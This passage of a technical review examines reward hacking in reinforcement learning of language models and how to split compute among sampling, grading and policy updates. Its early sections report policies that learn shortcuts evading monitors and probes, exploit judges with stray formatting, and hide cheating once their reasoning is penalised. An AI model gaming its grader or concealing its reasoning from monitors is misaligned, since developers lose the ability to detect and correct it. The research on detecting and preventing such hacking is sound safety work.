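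This method, gradient routing, has weaknesses too. The deleted neurons may contain useful skills. And if the policy starts writing only shortcuts, it has no honest answers to learn from. Dropping flagged answers from training is simpler but less effective. In Ward and colleagues' smaller experiments, dropping them led to shortcuts that the monitor could not detect. Wong and colleagues found that this filtering stopped the policy from shifting its activations to evade a probe, but the policy still found cheating answers that the probe missed.

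### Limits on the optimisation

Other methods, such as the KL penalty, restrict how the policy changes without trying to detect cheating. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) point out in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that keeping a policy close to a reference creates a conflict between preventing exploits and allowing real improvement. Gao and colleagues had earlier found no measurable benefit from the KL penalty.

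Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different restriction. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the answer, such as removing odd formatting, loses most of the score. A good answer can usually change slightly without losing much. The gradient measures how strongly the reward responds to small changes in the policy's parameters, and penalising a large gradient steers training away from sharp peaks. The policy maximises

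average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The supporting proof assumes that answers vary continuously and that their true quality changes smoothly, which is only loosely true of text.

The researchers tested the method on grade-school mathematics with two kinds of reward, one from fixed rules and the other from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer. The table shows the policies' true accuracy in percent.

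| Grader and policy size | Before training | No restriction | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Policies trained against the judge without a restriction learned to add stray brackets and invented tags, and the larger policy's accuracy collapsed. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, but it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy when the reward came from the rules. The gradient penalty gave the best result in every comparison and lengthened each update by only about 0.09 seconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. But policies trained with the judge and the gradient penalty were still less accurate than those trained with the rules and no restriction, so the penalty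 did not fully make up for a poor grader.

Some exploits lie in regions where the reward is nearly flat. If a judge accepts any answer that starts with a certain phrase, all such answers get almost the same reward. Once the policy writes only these answers, the gradient is close to zero and the penalty has no effect. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe this, but they warn that their method could favour such flat regions.

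An ensemble grades each answer with several reward models or judges and combines their scores, for example by taking the lowest. A policy then has to fool all of them to get a high reward, which is difficult only if their weaknesses differ. When Wong and colleagues' policies learned to evade one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34% on the same policies' answers, so an ensemble of these judges would probably have missed many of the same exploits.

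Early stopping needs a sign that hacking has begun, such as the self-internalization gap that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. *SimHack* (2026) instead predicts, before training starts, when hacking will begin, with a median error of 11.3%. Using these predictions to order problems and identify risky prompts delayed hacking by 96.6%. Ordering problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. The predictions cover only detectable hacking, so even if training stops in time, the policy could already have learned an exploit that the detector missed.

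### Should graders read the policy's reasoning?

A policy's written reasoning can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in its finished work. But if the reward depends on that reasoning, training can also change what the policy writes there. Wong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues showing that penalties based on the reasoning can fail to stop the cheating and teach the policy to hide it. Developers then lose evidence they could have used to find the problem.

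Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully solve this, because grading only the output can also make the reasoning less revealing, according to a 2026 study by Drori and colleagues that Wong and colleagues cite. A KL penalty may have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained a 32-billion-parameter model with such a penalty. The model still learned to hack, but its reasoning no longer reflected what it was doing, possibly because the penalty kept the reasoning close to the starting model's honest style while the reward changed the actions.

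Developers differ in what they show graders. The Qwen team's monitor checks commands, network requests and files for evidence, so it doesn't directly pressure the model to change its reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues' judge was given the reasoning as well as the answer.

TRACE (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) checks for shortcuts without relying on the content of a model's reasoning. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately and estimates the reward at each point. A model with a shortcut can earn a high reward after only a little reasoning, whereas a genuine solution usually needs more. In mathematics, TRACE outperformed the best monitor that read the reasoning, a 72-billion-parameter model, by over 65%. It also found loopholes during training that the researchers had not known about, so it could help to check passing answers that another monitor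 has cleared. If TRACE were used to set a penalty in training, however, the policy might learn to delay its shortcut until late in its reasoning.

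## How should compute be split when choosing among sampled answers?

Leaving training aside makes the problem simpler. A fixed model answers a question several times, and a grader picks one of the answers. More answers raise the chance that at least one is right, and more checks raise the chance that the grader picks it. Both come out of the same budget:

cost = S × (C_solve + V × C_check)

S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and the two C terms are the compute needed for one solution and one check. Majority voting picks the most common final answer without checking any solutions, so V is 0.

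Suppose a check costs as much as a solution and the budget covers 24 of them. That buys 12 solutions with one check each, or 4 solutions with five checks each. One check accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and five checks decide by majority. The system submits a random accepted answer, and fails if there is none. With p again for the model's success rate, and t and f for the shares of correct and wrong answers that the grader accepts,

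chance of submitting a correct answer = (tp/q) × (1 − (1 − q)^S), where q = f + (t − f)p

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second is the chance that the grader accepts at least one answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives this formula and more general versions.

| Model's success rate | 12 solutions, one check each | 4 solutions, five independent checks each | 4 solutions, five checks with identical errors |
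|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 80% | 88% | 75% |

On the harder problem, 12 solutions include a correct one 72% of the time, but 4 solutions do so only 34% of the time. This drop cancels the benefit of better checking. Extra checks help on the easier problem, but only if their errors differ, and repeated checks by one model tend to make the same errors.

### Majority voting against reasoning verifiers

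*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with reasoning verifiers at equal compute. In each test, the same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, wrote the solutions and checked them. The system averaged the scores from V checks of each solution and submitted the one with the highest average.

Counting only solutions makes verification look more efficient than it is. With 32 checks per solution, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But the researchers allowed each check twice as many tokens as a solution, so one solution with its 32 checks used as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions. The table counts compute for both solutions and checks, as a multiple of what voting used.

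| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Best gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to check, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to check, AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned to check, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted, GPQA Diamond | – | 2.5% | 256× |
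| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Verification becomes worthwhile roughly when voting stops improving, at about 128 solutions in the main experiment. It helped most on the hardest MATH problems, with a relative gain of up to 30%, because voting fails whenever the right answer is in the minority. The smaller gains of 1.7% on MATH and 2.5% on GPQA are uncertain because the tests had only 128 and 64 problems respectively, so each gain amounts to about two problems.

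Once a budget is large enough for verification, it still has to be divided. For the fine-tuned Llama model on MATH, Singhi and colleagues found the best split at each budget C and fitted

best number of solutions ∝ C^0.57

best number of checks per solution ∝ C^0.39

When the compute budget grows tenfold, the number of solutions should therefore increase about 3.7 times and the number of checks per solution about 2.5 times. The exponents come from one model on one dataset, although the researchers found that with other models, too, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution.

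### Cheaper checks

These results depend on checks that take at least as much compute as the solutions. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a scalar verifier with only 1.5 billion parameters. Scoring 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 2% of the compute needed to write them and 0.1% of the time.

Such a verifier is too weak to choose alone, so the researchers combined it with voting. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose five solutions give answer A and score 0.3 each, three give B and score 0.8 each, and one gives C and scores 0.95. Majority voting gives A, and choosing the highest-scoring solution gives C. Weighted voting gives B, because its total is 2.4, compared with 1.5 for A and 0.95 for C. The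 table shows accuracy in percent with 32 solutions per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest verifier score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

The verifier did worse than voting on all three mathematics tests when used alone, but combining it with voting added 0.5 to 2.2 points for almost no extra compute.

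Montgomery and colleagues also compared this approach with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifier, on AIME 2025. With two checks per solution, Heimdall did better only when the total budget exceeded the compute needed to generate roughly 35 solutions. The largest reported lead over Heimdall, 15.3%, came at a time limit of 13.8 minutes. By the researchers' timings, that is only enough time to generate about one solution and check it with Heimdall, so Heimdall had almost nothing to choose from. At 15.7 minutes the lead was 2.8%.

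Another option is to combine many imperfect verifiers, as Weaver does with up to 33 reward models and judges (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*). A plain average gives bad verifiers as much influence as good ones, but finding the good ones usually takes many labelled answers. Weaver instead estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often it agrees with the others.

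Weaver discards the least useful verifiers, then estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree with each other. For example, suppose verifiers A and B give the same verdict on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If their errors are independent, and each verifier is better than chance and equally accurate on right and wrong answers, then A must be 90% accurate, B 80% and C 60%. Weaver uses a more general version of this calculation, and needs labels for only about 1% of the questions to estimate how often answers are correct.

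When choosing among 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7% on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Majority voting averaged 72.2%, and using the unweighted average of ten leading reward models' scores gave 69.1%. At least one of the 100 answers was correct on 91.9% of questions, so Weaver chose a correct answer for most of the questions that had one.

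Running dozens of large verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute. A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute for verification by 99.97%. It was trained and tested on different questions from the same benchmarks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

In Iyengar's later test of the scores released with Weaver, choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86 to 93% accuracy on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA, below the 46 to 49% from a single call to a judge. The test shows that a combination of scores that works well on one subject can fail on another. It does not directly contradict the original result of 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, because it used answers from an older Llama model and a larger set of GPQA questions.

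### The limit set by false positives

In the formula above, the second factor approaches 1 as S grows, so more samples cannot raise success above tp/q, the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the worked example with one check and a 10% success rate, this limit is 31%, and 12 solutions already reach 30%.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on short programming problems. Models wrote programs until one passed the benchmark's tests, and a much larger set of tests then checked whether it was correct. Among programs that passed the first tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For some weak models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

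More attempts can also do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. On an easy problem that the model solves 80% of the time, the verifier usually accepts the first answer. On a hard problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the verifier usually rejects the first answer, but there is a 95% chance that it accepts at least one answer within 50 attempts. About five in six of the answers it accepts on the hard problem are wrong.

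Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission a reward of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined, even though they did not count the compute used by each attempt.

Iyengar found a higher false positive rate for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' results, which seem to point the other way, because the two studies measure different rates. Iyengar counts the share of wrong programs that pass, and Stroebl and colleagues count the share of passing programs that are wrong. Stronger models' errors are more likely to pass, but these models make far fewer of them, so a smaller share of their passing programs can be wrong. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass,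 about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass, the figure is about 12%.

Extra checks raise the ceiling only if they lower the acceptance rate of wrong answers (f) relative to that of correct ones (t). Iyengar tested this with votes among eight AI judges. On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the judges, so voting confirmed those mistakes. On GPQA, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points with 64 solutions per question.

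No fixed rule for splitting the budget worked well in every setting. Iyengar's alternative, SPLIT, measures the models and verifiers on a small labelled sample, then uses the formula to choose a split. The best version of SPLIT for each setting came within 0.8 points of the best split in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. A rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues' exponents was nearly optimal on MATH-500 but lost about 12 points in a test with several models, because it chose a model that needed more compute than small budgets allowed. The original study did not cover the choice between models, so this failure applies only to the adaptation.

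### When an agent's own model checks its work

A report or spreadsheet may have no single final answer to vote on, and the strongest models have no stronger model to judge them. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues at Google, 2026) addresses both problems by having the model check its own work, with access to the source files and tools.

The system compares ten attempts at a task. Suppose two of them take a company's revenue from a draft report and answer $100 million, while another uses the final report and answers $120 million. One copy of the model investigates the disagreement and finds that the final report replaced the draft. Another looks for errors that all the attempts share and finds that the currency should be euros. A third copy weighs the evidence, selects the best attempt and plans corrections.

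Shared errors are common. In one benchmark, when all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. The table shows average scores over five benchmarks of office and programming work.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
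| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with tools, no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, selection and correction | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, chosen by the benchmark's grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Selection recovered less than a third of the possible gain, and nearly all of that came from tasks where the attempts disagreed. Part of the improvement came from 18 sets of instructions that people had written on what to check. Without them, the full system's score with Opus fell from 56.1 to 53.8. AI judges graded much of the work, and on one benchmark the judge was Opus itself.

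Checking was cheap compared with generating the attempts. Selection cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and corrections cost about three times as much. The roughly 26,000 attempts cost over $100,000, or nearly $40 for every ten. Every method used the same ten attempts, so the experiment does not show whether fewer attempts with more checking would do better.

### Which lessons carry over to training

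The gain from combining varied verifiers seems to carry over to reinforcement learning. PyTorch developers at Meta, working with Stanford, used Weaver's scores as the reward in GRPO. On MATH-500, the Qwen3 policy reached 77.5% with 8 billion parameters and 82.9% with 32 billion. These results closed 65% and 44%, respectively, of the gap between training with a single reward model and training with known answers. The developers reported these figures themselves and do not mention any test for reward hacking.

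The compute used for checks matters in training too, but other lessons depend on a fixed model. The ceiling tp/q assumes that f stays constant, whereas training can raise f by making wrong answers that pass the check more common. Weighted voting is safe for choosing an answer because the result isn't used to train the model. As a reward, it would favour answers that are already common, and long training on the policy's own votes has ended in collapse.

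Selection also needs to find only one correct answer. If a verifier rejects a correct solution, another may still pass, but GRPO would train the model to produce the rejected one less often. A selector can stop at the first accepted answer, which saved 5 to 25% of the budget in Iyengar's simulations with almost no loss of accuracy. GRPO also needs rejected answers to compare with the accepted ones. VeriHarness doesn't score individual attempts, so it can't provide a reward for GRPO without further work.

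At a fixed score threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model more often than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each answering model, which suggests that the larger model's answers scored higher whether they were right or wrong. This problem may matter less in training, because GRPO compares answers from the same model and a uniform rise in scores would not affect it.

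## How should compute be split inside reinforcement learning?

Choosing among sampled answers takes compute to generate the answers and to grade them. Training also takes compute to update the policy. All three share the same budget at every step, so using more compute for grading leaves less for generation and updates.

### The cost of one step

A model needs roughly 2 FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication) per parameter for every token it reads or writes. An 8-billion-parameter policy that writes a 4,000-token answer therefore uses

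2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 4,000 = 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOP

A 4-billion-parameter judge that reads the answer and writes 1,000 tokens processes 5,000 tokens in total, which takes 4.0 × 10¹³ FLOP. Updating the policy on the answer takes about three times as much compute as writing it, or 19.2 × 10¹³ FLOP, because the update also requires a backward pass through the network to calculate how to change each parameter. The table compares several ways of grading. Judges write 1,000 tokens per verdict unless otherwise noted.

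| Grading method | Grading cost per answer (10¹³ FLOP) | Share of the whole step |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, 4 billion | 3.2 | 11% |
| Judge, 4 billion, one verdict | 4.0 | 14% |
| Judge, 4 billion, one verdict after 4,000 tokens | 6.4 | 20% |
| Judge, 4 billion, five votes | 20.0 | 44% |
| Judge, 4 billion, all pairs among 8 answers | 25.2 | 50% |
| Judge, 32 billion, one verdict | 32.0 | 56% |
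| Judge, 4 billion, all pairs among 16 answers | 54.0 | 68% |

Comparing every pair in a group of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for 8 answers and 120 for 16. Doubling the group doubles the compute needed to write the answers and update the model, but more than quadruples the number of comparisons. The judge also has to read two answers per comparison instead of one.

Five votes take five times as much compute as one only if the judge rereads the answer for each vote. Software that stores the judge's first reading cuts the compute for five votes from 20.0 to 7.2. Longer reasoning also adds relatively little compute by this measure, since the judge has to read the answer anyway. The high-effort judges that Liu and colleagues trained wrote 23 times as many tokens as the low-effort ones, but on a 2,000-token answer they would process 46% more tokens in total.

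FLOP counts understate how long it takes to generate text. A model can read all the tokens of an existing answer at once, but it writes a new one token by token, which leaves much of the hardware idle. A judge that writes long analyses is slow for the same reason. *DUET* (2026), a method for dividing a token budget in training, is based on the observation that generating answers is the largest use of resources.

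### What judges cost in practice

Liu and colleagues gave the reasoning judge and the policy 32 A100 processors each. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge occupied about 3,840 processor-hours. That is more than the roughly 800 to 1,500 processor-hours needed to train a reasoning judge, by the researchers' timings, not counting the labels from the gold grader.

When the judge compared pairs of answers, training took about six times as long on the same hardware. In the worked example, comparing all pairs among eight answers takes 6.3 times as many FLOP as scoring each answer once. The two figures would match if the judge was the bottleneck.

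Tournaments reduce the number of comparisons. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write research reports, using a 72-billion-parameter judge. The program pairs eight answers at random, the judge picks the better of each pair, and the winners get a point and move on to the next round. One tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons. The program can repeat the tournament with new pairings. Each answer's reward is its total points, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

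| Grading method | Judge calls per prompt | Hours for one pass | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |

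The untrained policy scored 32.1. Comparisons helped, but the scores jump around too much to show how many tournaments are best. One tournament took five times as long as separate scoring despite needing fewer judge calls, perhaps because each round has to wait for the previous one and each call covers more text.

One of the five separate-score methods, GDPO, reached 50.7 after two passes, level with comparing all pairs. Yang and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps, not hours, so the table doesn't show what separate scoring could achieve in the time that comparisons took. The same model supplied the rewards and scored the finished policies.

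Other designs also avoid the full set of comparisons. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses it only as a standard for measuring the accuracy of tournaments with fewer comparisons. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new answer with the best, middle and worst answers so far. For 16 answers, this takes 42 comparisons instead of 120, and judging can begin before the slowest answers are finished.

### Which error each choice reduces

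Using extra compute for more prompts per step makes each update depend less on the quirks of a few questions. Using it for more answers per prompt makes the group average more precise and the group more likely to include a rare success. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 8 answers has a 34% chance of including a correct one, and a group of 64 has a 96% chance.

Smaller groups can use FLOP more efficiently, though. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 and 64 answers per prompt on grade-school mathematics. The policy learned more from each prompt with 64 answers, but with 5 it reached similar accuracy using far fewer FLOP, especially on hard problems. This advantage shrank as training went on.

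Neither choice corrects the grader's errors. If a judge reliably accepts one kind of wrong answer, more sampling only estimates that false preference more precisely. Extra votes from the same judge don't help, because they reduce only the errors that vary from one verdict to the next. A larger judge or longer reasoning can remove some recurring errors, such as missing a step in a long argument, but may leave others, such as accepting near-empty answers.

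NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a larger reward model helped when training a 7-billion-parameter policy. It compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. Results on code differed by less than 1%. The largest model uses about ten times as many FLOP per token as the smallest, and the experiment did not test using that extra compute elsewhere in the runs with the smallest model. Extra training steps might not have helped those runs, since the policy was already learning to exploit the reward model.

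Yu and colleagues made the opposite choice for their quotation rewards, using a 4-billion-parameter verifier because scoring every quoted passage with a larger one would have taken too much compute. Their tests support this choice, since the 32-billion-parameter verifier used eight times the FLOP and brought no clear improvement.

A developer can find out which error dominates by having people label a sample of the policy's current answers and having the judge grade each one several times. If the judge's verdicts on the same answer vary, more votes should help. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, it needs more reasoning, more training or replacement. If the answers within most groups get identical grades, and those grades are correct, the compute is better used on different prompts.

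### Grading fewer answers

An expensive grader doesn't have to see every answer. If a cheap grader handles everything and passes a share u to an expensive one,

average cost per answer = C_cheap + u × C_expensive

When a problem has a known solution, the grader that uses less compute can be a set of rules. Huang and colleagues' combined verifiers worked this way, with a grading model re-examining only the answers that the rules had rejected. If the rules accept 60% of answers, the grading model has to check only the other 40%. However, any worthless answer that the grading model accepts still earns a reward.

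Where no rules apply, a reward model can decide which cases to send to a stronger judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter reward model that gives a preference between two answers and a measure of its uncertainty. The measure rises when the pair is unlike those in the training data. It deliberately excludes uncertainty that arises because two familiar answers are about equally good, since a stronger judge can't do much to reduce it. Pairs whose measured uncertainty is above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1.

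On RewardBench, the reward model alone scored 87.3% and R1 alone scored 92.3%. Sending R1 the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs gave 91.6%, while sending it the same number of random pairs gave 89.1%. R1 takes longer on the uncertain pairs because they are harder, but selecting by uncertainty was still more accurate for about the same running time, with 90.6% in 540 seconds compared with 89.1% in 541 seconds for random selection.

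The benefit in training was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with four answers per prompt and calculated each answer's advantage from the preferences among the four.

| Pairs sent to R1 | Share of pairs | Win rate on Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.1 |
| Most uncertain | 6.6% | 28.9 |
| Most uncertain | 18.3% | 29.8 |
| Random | 6.4% | 26.5 |
| Random | 17.5% | 28.5 |

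Sending a few random pairs to a better judge should not make a policy worse, so the 26.5 suggests that chance differences between runs are about as large as the gain. The researchers counted calls to R1 and left a comparison at equal FLOPs to future work. The method also cannot help when the reward model is confident but wrong, and a policy can exploit such errors without triggering a call to the better judge.

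Developers can also save compute by avoiding groups in which every answer gets the same grade, since GRPO learns nothing from them. With eight answers per group, a policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets them all right 66% of the time. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) samples a few answers first, estimates the success rate, and abandons the prompt if the group seems likely to end up all correct or all wrong. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) predicts each prompt's success rate from recent answers and divides a fixed number of samples among the prompts to make the update less noisy. *DUET* also controls how long each answer may run. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and half the usual tokens, it beat ordinary GRPO and trained 2.51 times as fast.

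These methods assume that the grades are right. If the policy can't solve a problem, correct grades are all 0 and the program goes on to another problem. If a judge wrongly accepts some of the answers, the grades are mixed and the group looks informative, so the program would use more samples on problems where the judge's errors mislead the policy. When all the answers in a group get the same grade, *Reasoning Arena* instead keeps them and uses a judge to rank them, so the judge runs only where the exact check can't separate the answers.

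### Verification against imitation

A developer could also skip the grader during training and fine-tune the policy on good solutions. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this approach falls behind grader-based training as answers get longer.

They compare two ways to use n examples. In imitation, the policy learns to copy n correct solutions by an expert. In verification, the policy writes n solutions and receives a grade for each. Each solution can have up to H tokens. It earns nothing until it reaches the correct answer, then 1 for each remaining token, so the reward depends on how early the solution reaches the answer as well as whether it does. If H is 1,000, a solution that reaches the answer at token 300 earns about 700.

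The theorem has three conditions:

- The starting policy's solutions vary widely, with some reaching the answer much sooner than others. The researchers call this heterogeneity.
- On every problem, the starting policy has at least some fixed chance of writing a solution that beats its own average reward by a clear margin. They call this anti-concentration.
- The number of examples n grows at least in proportion to H.

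Up to constants and logarithms, the shortfalls from the best expert that stays reasonably close to the starting policy are then

imitation: at least H/√n

verification: at most H/n

With n = H = 10,000, these come to 100 and 1. As n and H grow together, imitation's shortfall grows as √H while verification's stays constant. A policy trained by imitation has to reproduce a mixture of fast and slow solutions without information about which features matter. A policy trained with verification gets marks that show which of its own solutions did better, and anti-concentration guarantees that some of them are better. The bound for imitation is for the worst case in a family of similar experts, so imitation can do better on a particular task.

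The researchers tested this by training GPT-2 XL to produce a hidden five-token sequence that depended on the prompt. One version imitated correct solutions, and the other used reinforcement learning with a learned verifier. As H and n grew together, reinforcement learning's lead over imitation grew from 23% to 42%. When n was fixed and answers were very long, the verifier became less accurate and the policy probably began to exploit it. Imitation did better when the starting policy's solutions were nearly uniform, which fits the first condition.

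For competition mathematics, reinforcement learning at long lengths required too much compute, so Setlur and colleagues used best-of-N with a trained verifier instead. This matched imitation with an eighth of the tokens, or with less than a sixth of the training examples. Imitation was 2.1 points better on the problems whose solutions varied least and 4.7 points worse on those whose solutions varied most. These results are evidence about selecting answers more than about training on rewards. The comparison also counts only solution tokens, not the verifier's compute, so it supports using some compute for verification but doesn't show how much.

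### Comparisons at equal compute

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) comes closest to measuring the best split. Wilhelm and Kao held the total FLOP for generating responses, grading them and updating the policy roughly constant, and looked for the update share that gave the highest reward. They trained Qwen2.5 policies of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the best update share was about 0.72 with rule-based rewards and 0.44 with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

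The difference probably comes from the accounting. Under their formula, a LoRA update costs about 85% of a full one. If writing takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and a full update takes 6, a 3-billion-parameter policy with rule-based rewards has an update share of

(6 × 3 × 0.85) / (6 × 3 × 0.85 + 2 × 3) = 0.72

Adding a 7-billion-parameter grader that reads every token changes the last term to 2 × (3 + 7), and the share falls to 0.43. Both results nearly equal the reported optimum, even though the calculation doesn't consider what trains the policy best. Every run used two answers per prompt. The researchers varied the number of updates, which cancels out of the share, and the number of LoRA parameters, which barely affects it. In the runs that compared model sizes, a formula that didn't include the split predicted rewards best. Wilhelm and Kao warn against concluding that process reward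 models need less updating.

Their test results don't clearly show that using compute on the grader helps either. The best policy trained with the process reward model solved 71.4% of 500 test problems, and the best one trained with a simple check of the final answer solved 70.8%, a difference of three problems. The runs were also short, with at most 70 updates for this policy, and the grader's size never changed.

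No published experiment seems to settle how much training compute should go to grading. To settle this, an experiment would fix the total FLOP for writing answers, grading them and updating the model, including the compute used to train the judge. It would test grading shares of 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%. At each share, it would compare spending the grading compute on a larger judge, longer reasoning or more votes, with the rest going to prompts, answers and updates.

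The tasks would need exact answers or tests hidden from the judge, so that the final measure doesn't share the judge's weaknesses. Blind human comparisons could extend the test to writing. Runs would have to be long enough for exploits to appear, which took 700 steps or more in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would also need to track true quality throughout each run. Testing two policy sizes would show whether the best share changes as the policy grows, and three repeats of each setting would help separate real effects from chance.

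That makes 72 runs. If each one used as much hardware as a run by Liu and colleagues, the experiment would take about 550,000 processor-hours.
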